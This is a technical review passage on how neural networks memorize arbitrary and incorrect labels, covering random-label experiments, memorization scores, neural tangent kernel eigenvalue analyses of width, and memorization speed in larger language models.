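Attri and Guth found that as the dataset grew, a network needed to see each image fewer times to learn its label. If the network stored every label separately, this number would not depend on the rest of the dataset. They conclude that networks don't learn even arbitrary labels independently, and that adding unrelated images can help a network learn the labels of existing ones. The number also fell for images of random pixels under the fixed policy, so the images don't need to share edges or textures.

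Their fitted curve of a + b/n epochs also allows a simpler explanation. Each epoch has n/108 steps, so the total number of steps is

(a + b/n) × n/108 = an/108 + b/108

The second term does not depend on the size of the dataset. Attri and Guth report values of b between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three kinds of data, so this term is always about 700 steps. The results are therefore what one would expect if every run made slow progress for about 700 steps and then needed a fixed number of presentations per image, about 35 for random labels, 29 for random pixels and 10 for true labels. In 700 steps, a network goes through the smallest dataset 24 times but the largest only one and a half times. This difference would account for the fall even if learning one image didn't help the network learn others. The experiments don't identify the mechanism.

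Networks that memorize the same labels can also differ a good deal elsewhere. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on all 50,000 images with the same random labels and only the initial parameter values different. They measured how much the networks disagreed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. The divergence is zero when all the networks make the same prediction, and it is high when each is confident in a different class. By the end of training, it was almost zero on the training images. On unseen images, the networks became more confident and disagreed more with each other, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on true labels disagreed much less.

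The networks' disagreement on new images is evidence against the idea that they all label a new image by finding the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity. Networks that did this would agree with each other. With random labels, the networks did agree slightly more than 20 equally confident networks guessing independently would. The disagreement also fits with the networks having more parameters than they need to fit the training labels. Many different parameter settings can produce the same 50,000 labels, and the initial values influence which one training reaches.

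### Predicting random labels from an ordinary network

Training a network on random labels shows how much it can memorize when there is nothing else to learn. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) devised a test that works during normal training. They gave each CIFAR-100 image a second label, chosen at random from 10,000, and added an extra output layer, or "head", to predict it from the network's last internal features. Only the head learned from the random labels, while the rest of the network trained on the true classes as usual. For the head to succeed, those features must contain enough detail to distinguish individual images, even though classifying them doesn't require it.

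Becker and colleagues tried this with a WideResNet, a convolutional network whose layers widen in proportion to a factor w. In narrow networks, the head got many of the random labels wrong, but its accuracy rose with w to 100%. They also trained entire networks of different widths on random labels. The accuracy of those networks correlated strongly with that of the heads, which supports using the head as a measure of capacity.

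Part of the increase may come from the head. In the standard WideResNet design, the head receives 64w features, so with 10,000 labels it has about 640,000w weights. The random labels carry about 664,000 bits, so even the narrowest head has nearly one weight per bit, and wider networks have larger heads. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a smaller head could fit the random labels only for small subsets of the images. But when Becker and colleagues attached a head to an untrained image transformer on ImageNet, it could not fit the random labels, so in that case the head needed useful features to memorize them. The results show that wider networks can memorize more, but not how much of the increase comes from the features and how much from the larger head.

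The training method also changed capacity when the number of parameters stayed the same. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (which replaces fully certain labels with slightly less certain ones) all reduced the head's accuracy. In an ImageNet experiment with 10% label noise, strong weight decay reduced the share of noisy labels the network fitted to nearly zero.

### Memorization scores on ordinary datasets

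How much a network can memorize doesn't determine how much it will memorize when trained on mostly correct labels. Lukasik and colleagues studied this with Feldman's memorization score, which compares a network's predictions for an example after training with and without it. The score measures something different from the accuracy of a random-label head, and when Becker and colleagues computed both for individual CIFAR-100 images, the correlation was only 0.08. They point out that two nearly identical photographs with the same label can both have low scores even if the network has memorized both, because the network can predict either one's label after training on the other.

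Lukasik and colleagues trained ResNets, a type of convolutional network, with depths from 8 to 110 layers. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly. Up to that depth, accuracy on the training examples rose faster than accuracy on examples left out of training. In deeper networks, training accuracy was close to its maximum while accuracy on the left-out examples kept improving, so the difference shrank. On ImageNet, they compared networks of different widths from the MobileNet family. None of these fitted all the training labels, and the average score kept rising with size.

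The depth at which the average score peaks probably depends on the amount of training data. Lukasik and colleagues also list ordinary training and test accuracies for the CIFAR-100 networks. The gap between them was 23 percentage points for ResNet-20, 29 points for ResNets with 32 to 56 layers, and 27 points at 110 layers. This gap peaks at a greater depth than the average score does, probably because the scores come from networks trained on random samples of 70% of the images. A smaller network is enough to fit those 35,000 labels than to fit all 50,000, so the average score peaks at a shallower depth.

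In larger networks, more examples had scores close to 0 and more had scores close to 1, a split that the average doesn't show. Lukasik and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the depth at 32 layers and increased the width. They also sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with depth, ignoring changes smaller than a threshold.

| Change in score as depth increases | Share of images, threshold 0.05 | Share of images, threshold 0.1 |
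|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rising | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falling | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

The counts don't match the abstract. In both the 2023 preprint and the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, Lukasik and colleagues state that larger models memorize most examples less. At either threshold, though, fewer than half of the images had scores that fell, or rose and then fell, as model size increased. With a threshold of 0.1, rising scores were nearly three times as common as steadily falling ones.

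### Why scores rise for some images and fall for others

Scores can move in opposite directions even if larger networks differ only in being better at recognizing objects. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for two photographs of cats. One shows a cat in an unusual pose and is correctly labeled "cat". The other shows an ordinary cat, is slightly blurred, and is wrongly labeled "dog".

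| Network | Unusual cat, label "cat": trained with it | Trained without it | Score | Blurred cat, label "dog": trained with it | Trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Large | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both scores rise from the small network to the medium one because the medium network fits the labels more reliably. The medium and large networks both fit every label, but the large one can usually tell that the first photograph shows a cat without having trained on it, so the right label's score falls to 0.20. The large network is also less likely to mistake the second photograph for a dog, so it can only give the wrong label by memorizing it, and that label's score rises to 0.95.

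Better generalization can therefore lower the average score while the network memorizes the wrong labels more completely. For example, a dataset of 100 images might contain 90 easy ones with scores of zero, 8 like the unusual cat and 2 like the mislabeled one. The average score is then 0.064 for the medium network and 0.035 for the large one, even though the two mislabeled images have higher scores in the large network.

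Lukasik and colleagues found similar changes in real images. For a photograph labeled "plain", ResNet-20 gave that label a probability of 0.22 and "caterpillar" 0.39, while ResNet-110 gave "plain" 0.86. These probabilities presumably describe networks trained without the photograph, since ResNet-20 fitted it when it was included. If so, the score would have fallen from about 0.78 to 0.14. For a photograph labeled "willow tree", the probability of that label dropped from 0.74 with ResNet-20 to 0.20 with ResNet-110, which gave "forest" a higher probability, so the score would have risen from about 0.26 to 0.80.

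To illustrate why larger networks might do better on hard but correctly labeled examples, Lukasik and colleagues trained networks to separate two groups of points on a plane. One group formed a ring, and the other formed a larger ring around it, plus a few outliers in the middle. They left one outlier out of training and checked how each network classified it. A network with one hidden layer tended to draw separate small regions around the remaining outliers, so it often misclassified the missing point. A larger network with four hidden layers drew a single connected region that included the missing point, so it could classify that point correctly, and the point's score was lower.

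Lukasik and colleagues report that the images whose scores rose most were often ambiguous or mislabeled. One example is a photograph labeled "sunflower" that also shows a bee. Another has the same label, but both ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 usually classified it as "willow tree" or "forest". They based this judgment on selected images and did not count how many of the images with rising scores had wrong labels. The willow tree example is not clearly an error, because "forest" and "willow tree" could both be right. Many other rising scores may belong to hard, correctly labeled images that the smallest network, ResNet-8, failed to fit. It fitted only 66% of its training labels, which left plenty of room for scores to rise as the networks grew.

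A distillation experiment, in which a smaller network learns to match a larger one's output probabilities, gives some indirect support. When ResNet-32 learned from ResNet-110 this way, its training accuracy fell from 98% to 95% and its test accuracy rose from 69% to 73%. Of the images whose scores dropped, 97.2% had scores that rose with depth in ordinary training. This would make sense if many of these images had doubtful labels and the larger network gave some probability to better ones, but hard images with correct labels could behave the same way.

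Systematic errors could produce the reverse pattern. If a larger network learns to predict a common error, such as "automobile" for a truck, the scores of those wrong labels will fall even if the network fits every one of them. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that a label is right. Lukasik and colleagues used the labels that came with each dataset, so their results combine random errors, systematic errors and ambiguous images.

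## Why extra parameters speed up the fitting of arbitrary labels

The best-developed explanation for why larger networks fit labels faster assumes that the parameters move only a little during training, so the network's outputs change almost linearly with them. Training then follows an equation with an exact solution, which gives the time needed to fit any set of labels. Mathematicians have proved that training follows this equation in extremely wide networks, but it is still a conjecture that the equation explains the speed of networks of ordinary size.

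### An equation for the training error

Suppose a network has P parameters and n training examples, and its output is a single number, which should be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Let r_i be the error on example i, meaning the output minus the label. Let g_i be the gradient of that output, a list of P numbers giving how much the output changes per small change in each parameter. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by

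−η × (r_1 g_1 + r_2 g_2 + … + r_n g_n)

The output on example i then changes by roughly the inner product of g_i with this list (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). The new error is therefore

r_i − η × (K_i1 r_1 + K_i2 r_2 + … + K_in r_n), where K_ij = g_i · g_j

The n-by-n matrix K is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry K_ij measures how much an error on example j changes the output on example i.

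If K stays constant during training, every step multiplies the list of errors by the same matrix, I − ηK, where I is the identity matrix. K has n perpendicular eigenvectors, each of which is a pattern of errors across the whole training set that K only rescales. The scaling factor λ_i is the eigenvalue, and it is never negative. Each step multiplies the error along eigenvector i by 1 − ηλ_i, so the fraction left after k steps is

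(1 − ηλ_i)^k

The learning rate η must be less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or the error along its eigenvector grows. With η = 0.5, the number of steps needed to reduce the error along an eigenvector to 1% of its initial value depends heavily on the corresponding eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalue | Error left by one step | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 459 |
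| 0.01 | 99.5% | 919 |

If a larger network raises the small eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.02 and leaves the large one at 1, the slow part of the error takes half as long to shrink, and the fast part takes as long as before.

### Where true and random labels lie

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used this equation in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* to explain why random labels take longer to fit than true ones. They proved that a sufficiently wide two-layer network follows the equation closely when training starts from small random weights and changes only the first layer. They then trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST and 10,000 from two classes of CIFAR-10.

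The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while the random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster, as the equation predicts. As a worst case, Arora and colleagues also used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels, and training was very slow.

If each label is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, the expected squared projection of the label vector onto any eigenvector of length 1 is 1. On average, the error is therefore spread evenly across the eigenvectors, including those with the smallest eigenvalues, which determine how long training takes.

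Randomly flipping 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset produces a label vector equal to 0.8 times the true labels plus a random part, which accounts for 36% of the total squared length on average. The network fits the true-label part quickly and the random part slowly. Systematic errors, by contrast, follow patterns in the inputs, so they may lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, in which case extra width would do little to speed up fitting them.

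A network can fit a wrong label before it removes 99% of the error, though. After learning only the patterned part, it outputs about +0.8 for a cat, whatever its label. To fit a cat labeled −1, the output only has to fall below zero, which is 44% of the way from 0.8 to −1. The time to reach a given training accuracy therefore depends on small eigenvalues in general, whereas most of the theorems concern only the smallest one.

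Arora and colleagues never varied the width, so their experiments show why random labels are slow to fit but not why larger networks fit them sooner. The experiments are also far from meeting the conditions of the theorem, which requires the width to grow at least as fast as n⁷, where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, n⁷ is 10²⁸.

### How parameters change the eigenvalues

The matrix K contains the inner products between n gradients, each with P entries, so when a network has fewer parameters than examples, at least n − P of K's eigenvalues are zero. The error along the corresponding eigenvectors never shrinks. With 10,000 random labels and 8,000 parameters, for example, at least 20% of the squared error would remain on average, however long training continued. In the linear account, incomplete fitting is therefore the extreme case of slow fitting, because the error shrinks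 more slowly along eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues and does not shrink at all when the eigenvalue is zero.

In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2020) observed this change in a linear model built from random hidden units. With 20-dimensional inputs, the smallest eigenvalue became positive almost as soon as the parameters outnumbered the examples, and the training error dropped to zero at the same point. They also proved that, for random inputs on a sphere, the model can fit any labels once the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples by a logarithmic factor.

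For a classifier with ten outputs, an exact fit means matching ten numbers per example, or 500,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The perceptron that missed about 330 of Zhang and colleagues' random labels had more than twice as many parameters as numbers to match. Positive but very small eigenvalues could explain its misses, because errors along the corresponding eigenvectors might remain when training ended.

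More width can also raise the eigenvalues that are already positive. In the networks that Arora and colleagues analyze, the output is a sum over M hidden units divided by √M, so K is an average of M matrices, each determined by one unit's random starting weights. A narrow network has so few units that some error patterns may by chance have almost no effect on any of them. This is less likely in a wider network.

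At the start of training, adding a unit never lowers the smallest eigenvalue on average. This is because the matrix for M + 1 units is the average of the M + 1 matrices that result from leaving out one unit at a time, and the smallest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is at least the average of their smallest eigenvalues. By the same reasoning, adding a unit never raises the largest eigenvalue on average. This argument covers only the starting matrix under this scaling, and it doesn't give the size of the improvement.

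### Theorems on the smallest eigenvalue

Early proofs that gradient descent can fit any labels needed very wide networks. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a proof for two-layer networks that requires a width of at least a constant times n⁶/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinitely wide network. For deep networks, a direct comparison with infinite width requires on the order of n⁴ units in every layer, according to *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020).

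Later results need far fewer units. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, proved that the smallest eigenvalue is well above zero at the start of training once the parameters between the last two hidden layers outnumber the examples by a logarithmic factor. Ignoring logarithms, this takes only about √n units in total for n examples, or about 224 for 50,000. But the logarithmic factor is the eighth power of log n, which is about 190 million at that size. The theorem therefore shows how the required network size grows, but it isn't a practical guide to choosing one.

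Bombari and colleagues also measured the smallest eigenvalue in untrained three-layer networks and found that it grew in proportion to the square of the width. Their inputs gained dimensions as the layers widened, and they did not rescale the outputs to compensate, so the gradient of every example grew too. In this setup, each diagonal entry K_ii increases at the same rate as the smallest eigenvalue, and the ratio between them stays roughly constant. The eigenvalue's growth therefore doesn't mean that wider networks would train faster by the same factor.

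The data also set an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue, which extra width cannot remove. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, proved that in wide two-layer networks this eigenvalue is at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs. A network of any width therefore takes a long time to fit two nearly identical photographs with different labels. As a dataset grows, its closest inputs usually get closer. For points spread uniformly over a sphere in 11 dimensions, 1,000 times as many examples lowers the limit by a factor of about four. This may partly explain why Arpit and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets took longer to fit.

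### Diminishing returns from width

Once the eigenvalues are close to their infinite-width values, more width can't raise them much further. For random inputs on a sphere, Montanari and Zhong bound the remaining gap as a percentage of each infinite-width eigenvalue. This bound shrinks like √(n/P), apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the parameters halves it.

The table applies this rule to an eigenvalue of 0.02 in the infinitely wide network, again with η = 0.5. It ignores the logarithmic factors and assumes the lowest eigenvalue the bound then allows, so it illustrates the shape of the curve but doesn't predict the speed of any real network.

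| Parameters per example | Gap | Eigenvalue | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.01 | 919 |
| 16 | 25% | 0.015 | 612 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 0.0175 | 524 |
| 256 | 6.25% | 0.01875 | 489 |
| Infinitely many | 0% | 0.02 | 459 |

The first fourfold increase in parameters cuts the number of steps by 307, the second by 88 and the third by 35. Even the first increase raises the total computation, because it quadruples the arithmetic per step but removes only a third of the steps.

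The prediction agrees with the limit that Arpit and colleagues found on MNIST. It would also explain why that limit came later for noisy data than for real digits, since the patterned part of the labels doesn't depend on the small eigenvalues. This support is indirect because there are no eigenvalue measurements for the networks involved. The experiments took place a year before the neural tangent kernel was introduced in 2018.

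### Output scaling and the learning rate

The effect of width on K depends on how a network combines its hidden units. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, add up the outputs of the units without dividing by anything. They prove that, in a wide enough network, the loss after training time t is at most

exp(−M(λ_a + β²λ_b)t) × (the initial loss)

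whatever the labels are. Here λ_a and λ_b are the smallest eigenvalues of two kernel matrices, one for each layer of weights, and β is the initial size of the output weights. Doubling the width M doubles the guaranteed rate, which looks like a proof that larger networks memorize faster. But M appears in the formula only because E and colleagues don't rescale the sum. Each new unit adds to K, so all the eigenvalues grow together, including the largest. The learning rate then has to fall in proportion to 1/M to keep training stable, and this cancels the gain.

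Other choices of scaling give quite different results at a fixed learning rate.

| Source | Sum over hidden units multiplied by | Eigenvalues on a fixed dataset as M grows | Time to fit arbitrary labels at a fixed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and colleagues | 1 | Grow like M | Falls like 1/M until training becomes unstable |
| Arora and colleagues | 1/√M | Approach a constant | Approaches a constant |
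| *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* | 1/M | Fall like 1/M | Grows like M |

The last two columns follow from the size of the gradients at the start of training. When the learning rate is tuned for each width, the factor common to all the eigenvalues no longer affects the number of steps, which then depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the small ones. Extra width lowers this ratio in networks that are short of parameters but changes it little in very wide ones.

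A speed-up at a fixed learning rate could therefore come from a better ratio or from larger effective steps. Either explanation is consistent with a limit to the speed-up, since steps that grow too large make training unstable. Larger steps should speed up the fitting of patterned and arbitrary labels by a similar factor, while a rise in the small eigenvalues should mainly help with arbitrary ones. Width helps more with noisy MNIST data, which suggests that the small eigenvalues are responsible, but those networks may all have used the same learning rate. Researchers have run a learning-rate control for language models.

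### Networks whose features change

The equation requires K to stay nearly constant, a condition known as lazy training. Very wide networks can meet this condition because many units contribute to fitting the labels, so each one changes only slightly. In practical networks, the hidden units change substantially as they learn features, and K changes with them.

In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) calculated how wide a network must be for a proof of lazy training to apply. He wrote the proof for two-layer networks in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. It shows that, with high probability, the sum of the squared errors at time t is at most its initial value times exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel. Zhu assumes that λ₀ is positive for the dataset, the bias terms (constants added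 inside each unit) stay fixed, and training is continuous.

For 16 training examples, the required width is between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units, and for 32 examples it is at least 10¹⁶. Almost all of this width is needed to keep K constant. Making the initial matrix close enough to its infinite-width average would take only about 200 million units for 16 examples. The proof requires these widths, but smaller networks may well behave the same way. Zhu notes that lazy training doesn't describe feature learning in practical networks.

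The theorem guarantees a rate of λ₀/2, which depends on the data and the weight initialization and is the same for every width above the threshold. So even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that a wider network trains faster. The theorems of Arora and colleagues and of Bombari and colleagues don't compare the training times of two networks of practical size either.

*Dynamical Decoupling*, which showed that extra width can delay overfitting, studies networks whose features change during training. The training labels combine a simple pattern with random noise. The networks learn the pattern in a time that doesn't depend on the width M, but they fit the noise only after a time proportional to M, once the sum of the sizes of the output weights has grown to the order of √M. The paper derives most of these results with an approximation from statistical physics and rigorously proves only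 two simple statements.

This delay appears in a calculation that holds the ratio of examples to parameters fixed, so a network with twice as many units also has twice as many noisy labels to fit. A wider network wouldn't necessarily be slower on the same dataset, because all the initial eigenvalues would shrink together as the network widened, and a higher learning rate could compensate.

### Interference between examples

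A more intuitive explanation is that examples interfere with each other less in a larger network. When two similar images have different labels, a step that corrects the output for one makes the output for the other worse. In the linear account, the off-diagonal entries of K measure this interference, so it isn't a separate mechanism.

Extra width can help a network tell two nearly identical photographs apart. Suppose each photograph is a vector of length 1, and the angle between them is 0.02 radians, or about one degree. Arora and colleagues use ReLU units, which output zero if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. A unit helps most to distinguish the photographs if it is active for one and inactive for the other. A unit with random weights has a 0.02/π chance of doing this, or about 0.6%.

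For an infinitely wide network, their formula for K gives a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.0033. A network with 100 units has a 53% chance of containing no unit that separates the photographs in this way. If it contains none, its smallest eigenvalue is only about 0.0001. The table gives the number of steps needed to remove 99% of the error at η = 0.5.

| Network | Both photographs labeled "cat" | One labeled "cat", the other "dog" |
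|---|---|---|
| 100 units, none separating the photographs | about 7 | about 92,000 |
| Infinitely wide | 7 | about 2,800 |

When the two photographs have the same label, correcting the network's error on one also reduces its error on the other, so width makes almost no difference. When the labels differ, the corrections nearly cancel, and the wide network is about 33 times faster because it has some separating units, which respond to only one of the photographs. Most of this gain comes well before infinite width. A network with 10,000 units would have about 64 separating units, give or take 8, which puts its smallest eigenvalue within roughly 12% of its infinite-width limit.

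In the example, a wrong label conflicts with the label of a near-duplicate. Images of random pixels are usually far apart, so their labels should interfere less in a network of any size. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that random inputs are easier to separate.

There is little direct evidence about interference in trained networks. Arpit and colleagues hypothesize that spare capacity reduces it. If a network's features change during training, interference could also fall in ways that the initial K doesn't capture.

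### Richer features

Larger networks might also memorize faster because they have richer features. A wide network starts with a greater variety of random hidden units, a benefit the linear account already includes. E and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer network can fit arbitrary labels while staying close to a kernel method whose features are fixed by the initial weights, so such a network can memorize without learning new features.

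A larger network might also learn features during training that separate the examples better. Becker and colleagues' experiment with random-label heads gives only weak support for this, because the larger networks also had larger heads and the researchers didn't measure how quickly the heads fitted their labels.

*Dynamical Decoupling* gives some evidence against learned features as the cause of the faster fitting. In its model, the network loses the useful features it had learned as it fits the noise, and its error on new inputs ends up equal to that of a kernel method with fixed features. This may not hold for deep networks trained on photographs, because a single direction in the input determines the true labels in the model, and the patterns in photographs are much more complicated.

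It would help to separate these explanations if researchers trained networks of several widths on the same wrong labels, with a tuned learning rate, and measured K during training. If the initial eigenvalues predicted the training times, the linear account would be enough. If only the eigenvalues measured later in training matched the times, the explanation would have to include changes in the features.

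## Faster memorization in larger language models

The timing experiments described so far used networks with at most about 20 million parameters. Tirumala and colleagues were the first to study memorization speed systematically at a much larger scale, using language models of six sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Their labels were the actual next tokens of ordinary text, so the study provides only indirect evidence about incorrect labels.

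### Passes through WikiText-103

Tirumala and colleagues trained causal language models, which predict each token from the text before it, and masked language models, which predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Their smaller dataset, WikiText-103, has about 103 million tokens, few enough to train on many times. They trained without weight decay or dropout.

Larger causal models needed fewer passes to fit 90% of the tokens. Models of every size fitted 40% of the tokens within the first few passes, so size made little difference at that threshold. As the threshold rose toward 95%, the number of passes needed fell more and more steeply with size. Beyond 95%, the smaller models would have taken unreasonably long to train.

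Masked models were an exception at low thresholds. With 15% of the tokens hidden, the smaller models reached those thresholds first, and the larger models were first only above a threshold between 60% and 70%.

The models also differed in their training settings. The last column below divides the size of WikiText-103 by the batch size.

| Parameters | Peak learning rate | Tokens per batch | Steps per pass |
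|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.0006 | 0.5 million | about 200 |
| 355 million | 0.0003 | 0.5 million | about 200 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0002 | 1 million | about 100 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.00016 | 1 million | about 100 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.00012 | 2 million | about 50 |
| 13 billion | 0.0001 | 2 million | about 50 |

The largest model needed fewer passes than the smallest to fit 90% of the text, even though it took a quarter as many steps per pass and used a sixth of the learning rate. If anything, these settings should have slowed its memorization.

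The difference in batch sizes is a bigger problem for the second experiment, which used the RoBERTa corpus of about 39 billion tokens. This experiment measured how many steps a model took to fit a given share of its current batch. Among both causal and masked models, larger ones needed fewer steps at every threshold. But the 13-billion-parameter model processed four times as many tokens per step as the smallest one, so if it needed half as many steps, it would still have processed twice as much text.

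This second experiment also provides little evidence about memorization. At 0.5 million tokens per batch, one pass through the corpus takes about 78,000 steps, and at 2 million it takes about 19,500. During the first pass, each batch is text that the model hasn't trained on before, apart from duplicates, so a model that fits more of it is mostly better at predicting new text.

### The learning-rate control

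When networks of different widths are trained at the same learning rate, the wider ones may memorize faster only because they take larger effective steps. This may have happened in the experiments on small networks. Tirumala and colleagues trained several sizes of causal model on WikiText-103 at a range of learning rates and measured T(N, 0.9) for each. For every size, this number of passes fell as the learning rate rose, reached a minimum and then increased. At a fixed learning rate, larger models memorized faster.

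If larger models memorize faster at every learning rate tested, they also memorize faster when each model uses its own best rate. The large model would already be faster at the small model's best rate, and tuning its own rate could only help. A small model therefore couldn't get the same speedup just from a higher learning rate. Larger models were also less sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

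Tirumala and colleagues ran the control only on causal models. In the main experiments, the smallest models had the highest learning rates. This might explain why small masked models memorized faster at first, but the researchers didn't test it.

### Overfitting and forgetting

Early overfitting can't fully explain why larger language models memorize faster. Tirumala and colleagues measured how much of the training text each model had fitted before its loss on validation text first rose, and larger models had generally fitted more. Part of this difference may come from larger models being better at predicting any text, memorized or not.

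They also measured forgetting by taking a partly trained model, training it once on the whole validation set, and then going back to the ordinary training data. The share of validation tokens that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then leveled off. The lowest value, which they call the forgetting baseline, was higher in larger models.

This baseline mixes memory with general skill, because a larger model would predict more of the validation text even if it had never trained on it. In the 125-million-parameter model, training on the validation set several times in a row raised the baseline by only about a percentage point, and spacing out the repetitions changed it by about a tenth of a point. Much of the baseline may therefore consist of tokens that the model could have guessed without training on the text. Tirumala and colleagues leave its composition to later work.

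They also leave open why larger models memorize faster, and one of their side experiments makes the question harder. They gave the 125-million-parameter model a bigger vocabulary, with a new entry for each training sequence, but never used the new entries in the text. The model memorized faster, which they find surprising because, as they describe it, the extra entries barely increase the parameter count. But the entries add about 184 million parameters, more than the original model had, since WikiText-103 has roughly 240,000 sequences at their average length of 430 tokens and each entry needs 768 numbers. These parameters correspond to tokens that never occur, so it isn't obvious how they could help store the text.

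### Sample efficiency

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that larger language models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach the same performance with fewer examples or steps. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (excluding those that represent the vocabulary) on web pages and measured the loss on held-out text. A very large model was almost 100 times as sample-efficient as the smallest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the finding this way.

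Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss after S steps of training with large batches to

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (S_c/S)^0.76

where N is the number of parameters, N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and S_c is about 2,100. The first term is the lowest loss that a model of size N can reach with unlimited training on unlimited text. The second is the part of the loss that training has yet to remove. Solving for S gives the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss, here 3.0. The last column multiplies steps by parameters, which is roughly proportional to total computation.

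| Parameters | Lowest possible loss | Steps to a loss of 3.0 | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.37 | never | |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 21,600 | 1 |
| 300 million | 2.60 | 7,100 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 3,900 | 1.8 |

A model with ten times the parameters needs between a fifth and a sixth of the steps, but still more computation. For an easier target of 3.5, the billion-parameter model needs about half as many steps as the one with 100 million, though the formula is less reliable so early in training. The advantage grows as the target approaches the smaller model's limit. Tirumala and colleagues saw the same shape in T(N, τ), flat at low thresholds and steep at high ones.

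The second term of this formula is the same for models of every size, so a larger model reaches a given loss sooner because its limit is lower, not because it removes its remaining loss faster. Kaplan and colleagues say they have no solid theoretical explanation for these laws, so the formula describes the speed-up without explaining its cause.

### From right answers to wrong ones

If a larger model learns more from each example, it should learn both correct and incorrect labels faster than a smaller model, because training fits the model to the given labels whether or not they are correct.

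This is an inference, because Kaplan and colleagues did not measure training loss on individual examples or learning from false text. It is open to doubt because loss on held-out text falls when patterns in one example help the model predict others, and a randomly chosen wrong answer contains no such pattern. So a larger model might be better at extracting patterns but no better at storing exceptions.

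The other reason is that a pretrained model may already assign a high probability to the right answer, and a larger model is likely to assign it a higher one. For example, training text might contain the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The probabilities below are invented.

| Model | "Canberra" before training | "Sydney" before training | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
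| Large | 0.95 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

For each model to prefer "Sydney", the last number has to fall below zero. If every exposure reduced it by the same amount in each model, the larger model would need nearly three times as many exposures. To switch after the same number of exposures, the larger model would need a reduction nearly three times as large from each one. Networks that start from random parameters, like those in the random-label experiments, don't have this disadvantage at the start of training.

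Many false statements contain a wrong name or number, and these kinds of words shouldn't be an obstacle to memorization. Tirumala and colleagues found that a 355-million-parameter model memorized nouns, proper nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives. They think nouns and numerals help identify individual passages.

A direct test would insert the same false sentences into the training text of models of several sizes, along with true sentences that are equally improbable under each model. Researchers would tune the learning rate for each size, count the exposures needed before the model gives the inserted word the higher probability, and compare the results with those of models trained without the insertions. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, is useful for this kind of work because it lets researchers compare model sizes while keeping the amount of text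 fixed. It includes models with 1.2 and 8.3 billion parameters, with separate versions of each trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

### Tokens that a model could have guessed

The main objection to applying Tirumala and colleagues' result to wrong labels is that their measure, exact memorization, also counts tokens a model could have guessed. Larger models guess better, so they would score higher even if they stored nothing about the particular text.

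A language model can guess many of the tokens in a sequence without memorizing it. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked a billion-parameter model's predictions on sequences that it eventually memorized and on others that it never did. After 10,000 training steps, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the first group and roughly 40% in the second.

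Better guessing can't easily explain the results at high thresholds, though. Suppose a small model can guess 40% of the tokens in a new text and a large one can guess 50%.

| Threshold | Share of the unguessable tokens the small model must memorize | Share the large model must memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 83% | 80% |

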